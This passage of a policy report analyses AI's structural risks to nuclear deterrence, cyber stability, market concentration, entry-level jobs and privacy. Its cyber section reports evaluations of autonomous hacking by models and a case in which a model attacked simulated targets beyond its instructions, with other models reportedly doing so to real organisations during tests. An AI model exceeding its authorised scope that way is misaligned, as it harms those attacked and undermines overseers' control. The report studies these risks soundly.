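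The fear is much better documented. Saalman describes a 2018 Tsinghua University report by Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng, who argued that AI could weaken the credibility of nuclear retaliation without coming close to eliminating it. They wrote that American work on tracking mobile launchers had increased Chinese and Russian concern, and that leaders could end up choosing between attacking too early and losing the war. They suggested attacking the enemy's sensors, fooling its software and deceiving its planners, but admitted that these defences would make the security dilemma worse. They also wrote that stronger silos could solve part of the problem, and that better reconnaissance might calm states that cannot guess one another's intentions.

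Geist and Lohn add that the fear can spread from one rivalry to another. The United States wants to be able to track the mobile launchers of a minor nuclear power, and Russia and China worry that the technology will mature into a threat to their own launchers.

Changes in behaviour caused by this fear are harder to find. The best candidates are Russian and predate the 2019 article. In 2015 Russian television showed, apparently on purpose, a briefing slide of Status-6, a nuclear-powered underwater drone that would carry a huge warhead to the American coast and steer itself around defences. Geist and Lohn think Russia probably meant it as a last-ditch means of retaliation, though Western observers saw a doomsday weapon. They also link Russia's new Sarmat missile to doubts about whether the country's mobile launchers could still hide. Because Sarmat sits in a silo and carries many warheads,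 it is a tempting target and a good first-strike weapon, and it puts pressure on Russian leaders to launch while an attack is still under way. Even in these cases, Russia was at least as concerned about American missile defence and accurate conventional weapons as about AI.

The changes since 2019 have mostly had other causes. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) reports that New START expired in February 2026 with no successor, and attributes this to Russia's war in Ukraine and American worry about China's growing arsenal. France announced in March 2026 that it would enlarge its arsenal to support other European states. The United States has announced a much larger missile defence, the Golden Dome. China may be expanding its arsenal partly because it fears American detection, since more launchers are the obvious response,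 but no public document establishes its motives. Its white paper of November 2025 calls for early warning, rapid response and forces that can survive an attack, but any state in its position might want these.

| Part of the deterrent | Capability shown in public | Capability feared | Change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile missiles | Outside researchers study North Korean bases from satellite photographs | The United States follows Russian and Chinese launchers | Russia returns to large silo missiles, partly from this fear according to Geist and Lohn |
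| Submarines | No tracking of a whole fleet | AI-aided search exposes every submarine on patrol | None that a government has explained by AI |
| Command | AI in warning and support systems | A sudden strike cuts leaders off from their weapons | Perimetr, built before modern AI |
| Decision time | Hypersonic missiles, which do not depend on AI | Attacks too fast for people to assess | Several states promise human control |

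### Promises of human control

The nuclear states have been more willing to discuss who orders a nuclear strike than to discuss tracking. In its 2022 nuclear review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over that decision. Saalman points out that China's 2025 white paper returned to vaguer wording about "relevant weapons systems", and that the Trump administration published no nuclear review in 2025, which leaves the American position less clear. According to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026), India told a United Nations committee in October 2026 that humans should make the decision to use nuclear weapons.

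Written agreement has been harder to reach. *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI*, published by the Russian outlet Pravda.Ru and relaying the South China Morning Post, reported that the three countries were seeking a joint statement around a summit in Shenzhen in November 2026. It also reported that no nuclear-armed state had supported a United Nations resolution on the subject in December 2025, because they found the wording too vague. Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026), in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, reported that the leaders promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but gave no date and made no arms-control commitments. Daily Sabah's summary of the declaration, in *Trump, Xi, Putin end historic trilateral with 'peace declaration'*, covers fuel supplies and United Nations reform but mentions no agreement on AI. In December the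 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons also urged human control, but WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* notes that all nine nuclear-armed states had boycotted their conference.

Even a firm promise of human control would mainly prevent accidents, such as a faulty program starting a war. A president who believes that the other side has found his submarines would face the same choice about striking first whether a person or a machine carried out the order. The promise could still help indirectly, by discouraging states from automating retaliation when they feel exposed.

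### The four tests for nuclear forces

If the leaders of nuclear states believe that AI threatens their weapons, then AI has changed their incentives. Chinese and Russian writing suggests that some experts see such a threat. Nobody outside those governments can say how far leaders share this belief, or how much of it concerns AI rather than better missiles and satellites.

The harm would come from systems that worked as designed, and probably nobody would intend the war. But a state may build the detector partly to frighten its rival. Geist and Lohn point out that a state able to threaten its rival's missiles can extract concessions in a crisis without firing. War would then result from deliberate intimidation.

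One actor's restraint could matter more here than in most models of AI races, because there are few actors and much of the fear concerns the United States. If the United States verifiably kept short-range weapons away from Russian and Chinese launchers, Russia and China would have less reason to launch early. But it could not eliminate the technology for finding launchers, since private companies now sell satellite images and other states are improving their own AI.

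Whether states would prefer an outcome that none can reach alone depends on what each hopes to gain. During the Cold War both superpowers accepted mutual vulnerability grudgingly and wanted to escape it, and a government that expects to win the contest between hiding nuclear forces and finding them has little reason to agree to limit it. Participants in the RAND workshops thought that AI itself would be very hard to control by treaty, but that states could monitor the sensors it needs. Inspection is riskier for the weaker side. China has more than 600 warheads, against more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia, so it depends more on concealment, and an inspector who counts its launchers also learns something about where they are.

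## Cyber operations and the pressure to break in first

A country can build and store bombs at home for an attack on another's power stations, but if it wants to be able to shut the stations down by computer, it usually has to get inside their networks long before any war. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought AI could make this early intrusion more tempting. They reported a common worry that AI would strengthen attack more than defence in cyber operations, adding to the pressure on states to penetrate each other's networks pre-emptively and to escalate quickly in a crisis.

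They called this problem the "cybersecurity dilemma", the researcher Ben Buchanan's name for the security dilemma between states that hack one another.

### Why a defensive state breaks in

*The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (Buchanan, 2017) begins with how long a cyberattack takes to prepare. The attacker must get into the target's network, study it, write code for that particular system, and sometimes test the code on a replica. The resulting attack is hard to redirect at another target. A government that might want to attack in three years therefore has to break in well before then, even if it only wants the option as a deterrent.

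If the other government finds the intruder, its officials have to guess the intruder's purpose, because intruders hide it and the same foothold could serve for spying, a contingency plan or an attack due next week. Buchanan expects their guess to depend on how far they trust the intruding state, how important the network is, and how dangerous they think intrusions are in general. If they wrongly conclude that an attack is coming, they may escalate or try to strike first.

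Buchanan argues that even a state with no plans to attack anyone has reason to break in. Cyber attacks depend on secrecy, because a defender who knows what is coming can often block it. One of the best ways to find out is to read the attackers' files. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden show that the National Security Agency (NSA), America's signals intelligence agency, did this to a group of Chinese hackers who had been breaking into American networks. By Buchanan's account, the NSA got into five computers the group worked from. It found the source code of the group's new tools and details of future targets, including biographies of senior White House officials. American defenders could then use this information to protect their networks.

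If the Chinese operators had noticed the intrusion, they would have had little reason to think it was defensive. Buchanan points out that a defensive intrusion involves at least as much access as hackers needed for past attacks that wiped companies' computers. He also compares hacking with stationing troops in a rival's territory to watch for an invasion. The troops might also give a state better warning of an attack, but everyone would call sending them an invasion. Governments expect one another to spy, so they can hack for defensive reasons where they could never send soldiers.

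Applying this argument to AI involves three claims, each of which needs its own evidence: AI has made attackers more capable, it has helped them more than it has helped defenders, and states have therefore become quicker to break in or to escalate. AI could make attackers more capable while helping defenders at least as much, and even if it favored attackers, governments might not change their plans.

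### Stronger attackers

There is good evidence that AI systems have become much better at attacking computer networks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures the length of cyber tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time, based on how long a human expert would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 it estimated this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and two models released soon afterwards, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did better than either trend predicted. The estimates are rough because the longest task in the set takes an expert 12 hours and the newest models succeed at nearly all of the long ones.

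AISI also builds simulated company networks and tells models to take them over. In its tests that spring, a version of Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a small, undefended network in six of ten attempts. AISI then built a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published in December, reports that both OpenAI models took over this network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that the typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

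The test favoured the attacker in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and the network had automated protection but no security team to respond. A mistake in the setup also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Peter Haigh, deputy technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. But he noted that the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

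Developers have acted as if the danger is real. In April 2026 Anthropic said it would not make Mythos Preview generally available, and gave it to selected organisations for defensive work. Mosk (2026) writes in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* that Anthropic and OpenAI also restrict high-risk cyber uses in their public models, and offer less restricted versions only to vetted security professionals. Holding back a product costs a company sales, so these decisions are some evidence that the companies' concern is sincere, although calling a model too dangerous to sell also advertises it.

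Outside the laboratory, AI so far seems mostly to have made attacks faster. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*, relaying TechCrunch, says that the NCSC has recorded several attacks with autonomous hacking tools since September 2026. The attackers exploited old weaknesses such as easily guessed passwords, but found them within minutes.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

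It is much less clear that AI has helped attackers more than defenders, because both need the same skill. Someone who finds a software flaw can either exploit it or fix it.

In a paper on how the balance between offence and defence scales, also from 2019, Ben Garfinkel and Dafoe argued that when both sides invest more, attackers may gain at first and defenders later. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and the attacker and the defender each find any given flaw with the same probability *p*, independently of each other. The defender repairs every flaw it finds, so the attacker can use a flaw only if it found the flaw and the defender missed it, which has probability *p*(1 − *p*). The chance that the attacker has at least one usable flaw is 1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *p*))¹⁰.

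| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that the attacker can get in |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 9% |

A program becomes much less safe if AI raises both attackers' and defenders' chances of finding a given flaw from 1% to 50%, but much safer if it raises them from 50% to 99%. Nobody knows where most real software falls in this range. New code also brings new flaws, and *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an update to an international scientific review, warns that AI coding assistants can add vulnerabilities to widely used applications.

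People usually argue that attackers have the advantage because they need only one flaw, while defenders must fix them all. But the same update notes that an attacker often has to take many steps after getting in, and each gives the defender a chance to notice. If a security team had a 5% chance of spotting each step of AISI's 32-step attack, it would catch about four attacks in five. AISI's networks had no such team, so we can't tell from the tests how much a good one would help.

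AI has also done well at defence in contests. In a challenge run by DARPA, the American military's research agency, the finalist teams' systems together found 77% of the artificial flaws in 54 million lines of code and repaired 61%. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) describes matches in which AI agents attacked opponents' systems and defended their own. When defenders had to keep their services running, the two sides' success rates did not differ by a statistically significant amount, which the paper interprets as near-parity. That result could also mean there were too few matches to detect a difference.

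Mosk's study of Project Glasswing is closer to real conditions. Through this programme, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a group of large American firms, including Apple, Google and Microsoft. Mosk compared them with technology companies in China and Russia, which Anthropic's terms excluded. After the launch, the firms with the model disclosed more than twice as many flaws in their software as they otherwise would have, and took no longer to fix reported flaws. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of these firms' flaws within a month of disclosure, and that share fell by about two thirds afterwards.

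The number of exploited flaws did not change relative to other large firms outside China, so the fall in the exploited share does not mean there were fewer attacks. If disclosures more than double while attackers exploit the same number of flaws, the exploited share more than halves, so most of the fall comes from the increase in disclosures. Publishing many more flaws did not visibly help attackers, as people had seriously worried it would, but the study can't show that it hurt them either. Mosk treats the fall as "suggestive rather than established" because only 13 firms had the model.

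The study also doesn't cover the time customers take to install a vendor's fix, which may be months. Anthropic said that its partners had found over 10,000 serious flaws within a month, most of them still undisclosed. Mosk measured about 470 additional disclosures a month. Vendors may therefore have a long queue of known, unfixed flaws.

Glasswing tested giving the better tool only to defenders, so we can learn little from it about what happens when everyone has the tool. Bengio and colleagues conclude that the balance between attackers and defenders depends partly on choices about who gets access. Attackers can use a tool that fails nine times in ten. Bengio and colleagues note that defenders in critical sectors have a lasting handicap, because they can't easily adopt AI tools without a standard way to check their quality.

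Organisations with little money are likely to be worse off than any average suggests. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) examines organisations that run old systems and face AI-assisted attackers without AI defences. In the invented example, if attackers find half the flaws and the defender still finds only 10%, the attackers get in more than 99% of the time. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) extends the point to countries cut off from the best models by price, poor infrastructure or another state's export rules. So AI may have improved defence at Microsoft while worsening it at a small hospital.

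### Have governments become quicker to break in?

Even if AI did favour attackers, it might not make states break in earlier. Buchanan's argument depends on access taking a long time to build. If AI cuts a year's preparation to a week, a government that wants the option of an attack can wait for a crisis, and has less reason to enter its rival's network in peacetime. But the rival then gets less warning, so it has more reason to monitor the first government's networks from inside as a defence. Better defence could prompt earlier attacks, because an intruder who expects AI to find its foothold soon has to use it before then.

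An advantage for attackers does not necessarily reward striking first in a crisis. In the nuclear game, better detection made a first strike more attractive because it let one side destroy the other's means of retaliation. But a state that shuts down its rival's power grid leaves the rival's hackers free to do the same in return. In the newspaper article *防止一场人工智能世界大战* ("Preventing an AI world war"), 杨 and 张 argue that attackers' advantage gives states a strong reason for restraint, since even the country with the best AI would remain exposed. This argument is weaker when the target is the rival's nuclear command system, because a successful attack might prevent retaliation.

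Governments hide both their intrusions and their reasons for them, so direct evidence that their behaviour has changed would be hard to get. Buchanan's best example of a defensive intrusion became public only through a leak. Official assessments offer some indirect evidence. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) judges that AI is unlikely to change hostile actors' goals fundamentally but is highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. This is compatible with the structural claim, which also assumes that motives stay the same, but a government could become more efficient without deciding to break in any sooner. techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* says the centre expects states to be able to use AI in their cyber operations by 2028, which is also a forecast about ability.

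BOL News' *US-China military AI race raises alarm over nuclear escalation* reports a warning from American and Chinese experts in a dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University. They fear that one country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and that the other country might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate before officials had worked out what happened. This is the kind of misreading Buchanan describes, but with less time to correct it. The scenario is hypothetical. The experts proposed measures including a hotline for AI incidents.

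Some dramatic events of 2026 that can look like evidence for the structural claim are misuse or malfunction. A spy agency that uses AI to steal more documents is misusing it, and this would support the structural claim only if AI had changed the agency's reasons for breaking in. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), a model attacked simulated targets that its instructions did not cover, and other models have done the same to real organisations during tests. Those are malfunctions, but they could still worsen the dilemma, because a government that finds a runaway agent in its networks may suspect that someone sent it.

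### The four tests for cyber operations

AI has clearly changed some people's incentives. Mosk found that independent researchers, who earn bounties for reporting flaws, moved away from the software of firms that had Mythos Preview and toward other companies' code. A similar change among governments is plausible but unproven, and Project Glasswing might provoke one. Its purpose was defensive, and repairs to Microsoft's software protect Chinese users as well as American ones. But a Chinese official knows that a model that finds flaws to repair can also find flaws to attack, and that Chinese firms can't have it. He can't easily verify which of the two the Americans are using it for.

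In Buchanan's argument, states intrude deliberately and their hacking tools work as designed. The unintended harm is the escalation that follows when a victim misreads an intrusion. If every state intrusion counts as misuse, the escalation begins with misuse, even when the intruder only wanted to protect itself.

A state that stopped hacking would probably not persuade its rivals to stop, and it would lose the warning its own intrusions provide. A single AI developer has more influence, at least for a while. When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April, no public model came close to it in the evaluations Mosk cites. By December, AISI had watched two OpenAI models take over a much harder network, and attackers could download simpler hacking tools for free. Withholding the model gave some defenders a head start of a few months.

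The evidence is mixed on whether the parties would prefer a bargain. In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would steal intellectual property by hacking for commercial gain. Attacks traced to groups in China then fell sharply, but 杨 and 张 note that the fall began before the agreement and may reflect a reorganisation of China's military and cyber agencies. The agreement also did not cover ordinary espionage. A broader ban on intrusion would hurt some states more than others. Buchanan suggests that the United States depends less than other countries on breaking into networks for warning, because its partnerships with telecommunications companies let it monitor so much traffic. Its rivals would therefore lose one of their main sources of warning under a ban, while the United States would keep its own.

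## Market concentration, job loss and privacy

Zwetsloot and Dafoe cover the economy in one sentence, which links AI to monopoly through increasing returns to scale, to job loss through cheaper substitutes for labour, and to the erosion of privacy through easier trade in data. Each link is conditional, so testing it means checking both whether AI has had the effect they describe and whether the harm has followed. The evidence on jobs is much better than the evidence in the nuclear and cyber cases, because employers keep payroll records that aren't classified.

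### A few companies that keep overtaking one another

A company has increasing returns to scale when its average cost falls as it sells more. This is true of AI developers because training a model costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a hundred million. Bengio and colleagues report that developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and that this cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

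Costs that rise this fast can reduce the number of developers even while their market grows. If customers pay developers a total of *M* dollars a year beyond the cost of serving them, and each developer must spend *F* a year on training, at most *M*/*F* developers can break even. With invented figures of $10 billion for *M* and $1 billion for *F*, the maximum is ten. If *M* doubles every year while *F* grows 3.5-fold, the maximum falls to five after one year, three after two and one after three. If *M* also grew 3.5-fold, the maximum would stay at ten.

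Developers choose how much to spend, so they partly determine *F*. The economist John Sutton argued in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) that when extra spending buys a visibly better product, the top firms respond to a bigger market by outspending one another, and few new firms can enter. If he is right, AI could keep becoming more popular without the number of leading developers growing much.

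None of those developers seems to have secured a lasting lead yet. The research institute Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of what models can do. OpenAI's GPT-4 led that index for about a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed hands 17 times since then, and the median leader held it for about seven weeks.

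Counting leading models exaggerates the rivalry between companies, though, because some replaced a model from the same company. Epoch AI lists the reasoning models that set a new record from September 2024 on. Four of the first five came from OpenAI and one from Google DeepMind, so only two of the four changes in the lead were between companies. Every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, and never by less than four.

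Customers who don't need the best model now pay much less. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* calculated that the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the first ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, help keep prices down, because a developer can't charge a monopoly price for long if its customers can soon download something nearly as good. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best models overall.

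There is much less choice among the companies that supply the developers. Nvidia designs most of the chips used to train AI, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out most of the world's cloud computing. Bengio and colleagues report that AI developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres. These suppliers earn money whichever model is ahead, so turnover at the top of the index is a poor measure of their power. The index may also understate the leading developers' advantage, because they use more capable systems internally than they release.

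AI could favour big companies in other industries too, but some early signs point the other way. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) note in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a study of American payrolls, that Americans are applying to start businesses at well above the pre-pandemic rate. They also cite early research suggesting that startups built around AI need fewer people. If a firm of ten can now do what used to take fifty, AI has lowered the size at which a company can compete. Nobody knows yet whether such firms will stay independent or sell to large companies.

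AI developers have increasing returns, so Zwetsloot and Dafoe's condition seems to hold for them, but none has become a monopolist. A monopoly would fit the idea of structural risk awkwardly. Competing developers spend billions to win market share, so they intend the concentration, even if they don't intend the higher prices or poorer service that customers may get from it. The winner also wouldn't want the old market back, which is the difficulty that monopoly caused for the formal definition earlier in this report.

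The single-actor test has different results at different levels of the industry. If one developer left the market, its customers would move to the others and concentration would rise slightly. Nvidia or TSMC, by contrast, could make computing cheaper on its own. More competition among developers may not be safer. In the race models, adding competitors made disaster more likely, so a regulator who broke up a dominant developer to protect customers might speed up a race.

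### Fewer jobs for 22-year-olds

Brynjolfsson and his co-authors at Stanford used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. They followed a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month. They ranked occupations by how far a language model could do their tasks and divided them into fifths. The exposed occupations include software developers and customer service staff, but not construction workers.

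They found no sign of widespread job loss. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment at these firms grew by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by 10% in the other three. The exposed occupations therefore had 19% fewer young workers than if they had kept pace with the rest (89 instead of 110 for every 100 in 2022). The same calculation with data to July 2025 gave 15%. Older workers show no comparable gap.

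Firms made this change mostly by hiring fewer young people. They did not dismiss more of them, and base pay changed little. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's data on what people ask Claude to do, which separates uses that take over a task from uses that help a person with it. Employment of young workers was about 10% lower for each standard deviation by which an occupation leaned toward uses that take over tasks. Uses that help people were associated with no significant change in employment for young workers and slightly higher employment for workers over 40. This contrast is the study's closest evidence that AI has made replacing labour profitable.

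Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they have not shown that AI caused the gap, and their own checks found three reasons for caution. One is that exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic, gaining about 13 percentage points on the least exposed, and have since lost about 30. About 13 points of that fall reversed the earlier gain, which leaves about 17 to explain.

Education is harder to control for. Among young workers, the most exposed fifth of occupations did 18 points worse than the least exposed, but the gap fell to 9 points when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for the share of college graduates in each occupation. The smaller figure is more accurate if something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling, hurt graduates. But if AI does best at what colleges teach, the adjustment removes part of the effect it is supposed to isolate, and the larger figure is more accurate.

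The third problem seems to me the most serious for anyone who wants to apply the 19% to the whole country.

The Census Bureau's American Community Survey, which covers the whole workforce, shows a gap of about 2 points between the most and least exposed young workers from 2022 to 2024, with a margin of error that includes zero. ADP's payroll data show a gap of 13 points over the same years. The ADP clients in the study are larger than the average American employer and have more staff in exposed occupations, so the national effect may be real but several times smaller than the payroll data suggest.

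### The case against remote work

*The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) argues that remote work, rather than AI, explains a fall in early-career hiring that other researchers have blamed on AI. It draws on 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. In all four countries, the share of new hires going to early-career workers is 8 to 11 points below its 2019 level (Fortune, 2026). The occupations most exposed to AI are largely the ones that people can do from home (rank correlation 0.77), so a study that measures only one of these factors may pick up the effect of the other.

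Their model of why remote work hurts juniors treats a new hire as an investment. The value of a junior to the firm is

*V*ⱼ = (*y* + *λV*ₛ)/(*r* + *λ* + *δ*)

where *y* is the yearly profit on the junior's work after pay and supervision, *V*ₛ is the value of a senior, *λ* is the rate at which juniors become seniors, *r* is the interest rate and *δ* is the rate at which juniors leave. Suppose a senior is worth $100,000, *y* is $5,000, and *r* and *δ* add up to 0.25. If juniors take two years on average to become seniors (*λ* = 0.5), each is worth about $73,000. If they learn half as fast because nobody sits next to them, the figure falls to $60,000. If supervising them by video also cuts *y* to $2,000, it falls to $54,000, and hiring a senior looks better by comparison.

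Lambert and Schindler found that AI and remote work, examined separately, were each associated with a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025, comparing occupations two standard deviations apart in exposure. When they estimated both effects together, the effect of remote work remained, while that of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. They also found that firms and regions that had advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 hired relatively fewer juniors afterwards.

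*Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, a post in economist David Deming's newsletter Forked Lightning, points out that junior hiring began its relative decline in early 2022, months before ChatGPT. This timing supports the remote-work explanation. But the post's title suggests that the two causes may have worked in sequence, with remote work breaking office jobs into separate, written-down tasks that software could then take over. If so, it would be a mistake to use statistics to choose one cause over the other.

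Brynjolfsson and colleagues replied by running the same kind of estimate on their payroll data, and exposure to AI still predicted a lower junior share of hiring. They suggest that the results differ because Lambert and Schindler used online profiles and job advertisements. They also found the gap among young workers in jobs that can't be done from home, such as bank teller and receptionist, and it kept widening into 2026. Lambert and Schindler, whose data end in 2025, don't claim to have ruled out large effects of AI.

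Other researchers have studied people who actually use AI, instead of guessing who uses it from their occupation. Lambert and Schindler summarise a Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard, who linked surveys of AI use to official employment records and found little effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT appeared. Such a study is good at showing what happens to people in work, but it is less suited to finding people whom nobody hired, and the American gap is among those people. A policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, says that others have found similar falls in the hiring of young, exposed workers in the United States and Britain.

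If remote work explains most of the decline, the young workers have still suffered a structural harm, but video calls and shared documents caused it. AI would then fail the first of the four tests. On present evidence, AI probably explains some of the gap in the payroll data, but no one can say with confidence whether it explains a tenth of the gap or most of it.

### Who trains the next seniors?

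A fall in junior hiring could hurt employers in a different way from the lost sales in the earlier layoffs model. Lambert and Schindler warn that a lasting decline would deplete the supply of experienced workers. An invented example shows why firms might let that happen.

Suppose a junior costs $60,000 in the first year and does routine work worth $50,000, so the firm loses $10,000. Once trained, the worker brings $50,000 of profit to whoever employs them, but half of trained workers leave for another firm. The firm that trained them can therefore expect $25,000 back, so it hires. Now suppose AI does much of the routine work, and the junior's share is worth only $20,000. The firm loses $40,000 in the first year, still expects $25,000 back, and stops hiring. Yet the industry would gain $10,000 from every junior it trained, and if all firms trained juniors, each would hire about as many experienced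 workers from its rivals as it lost to them.

In this example every firm follows its own interest and ends up worse off, and a single firm that kept training would lose $15,000 on each junior. The example passes all four tests, which neither monopoly nor privacy does. But firms could escape this outcome in several ways. Juniors could accept lower pay, although Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that base pay for young workers has barely changed. Firms could also pay trained staff enough to stay. And a shortage of experienced workers would make them more valuable, so training would become profitable again once each was worth more than $80,000. That correction might take a decade, which would be too late for people who had spent those years looking for a first job.

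The losses would also fall unevenly. In the payroll data, employment of workers in their forties grew by about 10% in the most exposed occupations. These workers, the firms' customers and the sellers of AI software may all be better off, so they have little reason to support a remedy.

### What your friends' data say about you

*Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) showed that data can be cheap even when people value privacy highly. When one person shares data, it also reveals something about everyone who resembles or knows them, and those people then have less reason to protect the rest of their information. So the fact that most people hand over their data in return for a free service doesn't show that they place little value on privacy, as economists used to infer.

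In their model, a platform tries to estimate something about each user, such as what they would pay for a product. "Leaked information" is the amount by which data reduce the platform's average squared error. One unit is worth 1 to the platform and costs the user *v*, so a sale creates value if *v* is below 1 and destroys it if *v* is above 1. The platform offers each user the lowest price that the user will accept. When each user's characteristic has a variance of 1, and so does the noise in the data, that price is

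*p* = *v*(1 − *L*)²/(2 − *L*)

where *L* is what other people's data have already leaked. If nobody else shares, *L* is zero and the price is *v*/2. If one other user shares, and the correlation between the two is *ρ*, then *L* is *ρ*²/2. The table follows from these formulas for two users who value privacy equally.

| Correlation between the users | Price paid to each | Highest *v* at which the platform still buys from both |
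|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50*v* | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.41*v* | 1.31 |
| 0.8 | 0.28*v* | 2.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.22*v* | 2.82 |

The last column shows the harm. With no correlation, the platform buys data only when they are worth more to it than privacy is to the users. With a correlation of 0.9, it also buys from people who value their privacy at almost three times what the information is worth.

Suppose *v* = 2 and the correlation is 0.9. If both users sell, each gets 0.44 and loses 1.25 worth of privacy, a net loss of 0.81. The platform gains 1.25 in information, pays out 0.89 and keeps about 0.37. A user who refuses alone still loses 0.81, all of it through the other user's data, so refusing gains them nothing. If both refused, neither would lose anything. The platform could break such a boycott only by paying the first seller 1 and the second 0.44, more than the data are worth to it. Two users could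 easily arrange a boycott, but coordinating one among two hundred million would be impossible.

Acemoglu and colleagues found that competition between platforms doesn't prevent harmful data sharing and can make it worse. In their model, the harm arises only when people who value their privacy highly have something in common with other users. Data sharing is efficient for users who don't much mind what a platform knows about them.

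They considered several remedies. Taxes set separately for each person would restore the best outcome, but the government would need to know how much each person values privacy. A single tax on all data sales would stop beneficial sales as well as harmful ones. They prefer a trusted intermediary that collects everyone's data and passes on only the data of willing sellers, after removing whatever those data reveal about everyone else. The intermediary would have to know which facts about one person reveal facts about another, and it would have to be trustworthy with everyone's data.

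AI makes that harder. The model contains no AI, but better inference has roughly the same effect as a higher correlation, because software that finds more connections between people can learn more about each person from everyone else's data. In the table, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts the price nearly in half and more than doubles the highest value of privacy that a platform will override.

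### Finding people who did not give their names

Language models are already good at this kind of inference. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich gave models Reddit users' public comments and asked them to guess attributes such as location, income and sex. The best model's first guess was right up to 85% of the time, at about a hundredth of the cost of using people. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Simon Lermen and colleagues tested a system that matches pseudonymous accounts to the people behind them. It identified up to 68% of the users in a test, and 90% of the matches it made were right, while the best older method found almost none. In tests like these, researchers know that the data contains the right answer, which someone trying to identify one anonymous critic often can't be sure of.

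This required no change in the law and no newly published information. When people wrote their comments, they were protected by the many hours an investigator would have needed to link them to a name. Once the linking takes little effort, an employer or a stalker who would never have hired an investigator has a reason to look. That is very close to what Zwetsloot and Dafoe meant by a change in structure, though the person who looks may well be misusing the tool.

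Governments and companies have deliberately exploited the fact that AI makes it easier to infer things about people from data. Clearview AI collected billions of photographs of faces from the web and sold police forces a way to search them. The collection could include people who had never posted a picture of themselves, because a friend had. The Dutch data protection authority fined the company 30.5 million euros in 2024 for building an illegal database. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission published early findings on "surveillance pricing", in which sellers can use details such as a shopper's location or browsing history to set an individual price. In March 2025 Axios reported that the State Department would use AI to review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of foreign students and cancel the visas of those who seemed to support Hamas.

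These cases show what firms and states are willing to do, but they don't measure how much surveillance AI has added. Without AI, the State Department could still have hired people to read some of the accounts, though certainly fewer. Bengio and colleagues covered privacy in the main international review of AI risks in 2025 but left it out in 2026 because they narrowed the scope to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities.

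In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk, and OpenAI quickly agreed to supply models for classified work. Anthropic's refusal had a limited effect because the company seemed replaceable, but OpenAI said that its own agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance. If that limit holds, the refusal may have helped to set a standard that OpenAI felt obliged to match.

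### Harms with winners

An arms race can leave both sides poorer and less safe, so that each would sign a treaty it could trust. In most of the economic cases, one side has no such reason to accept limits, because a monopolist, an experienced programmer or a data broker may benefit from the change that hurts someone else.

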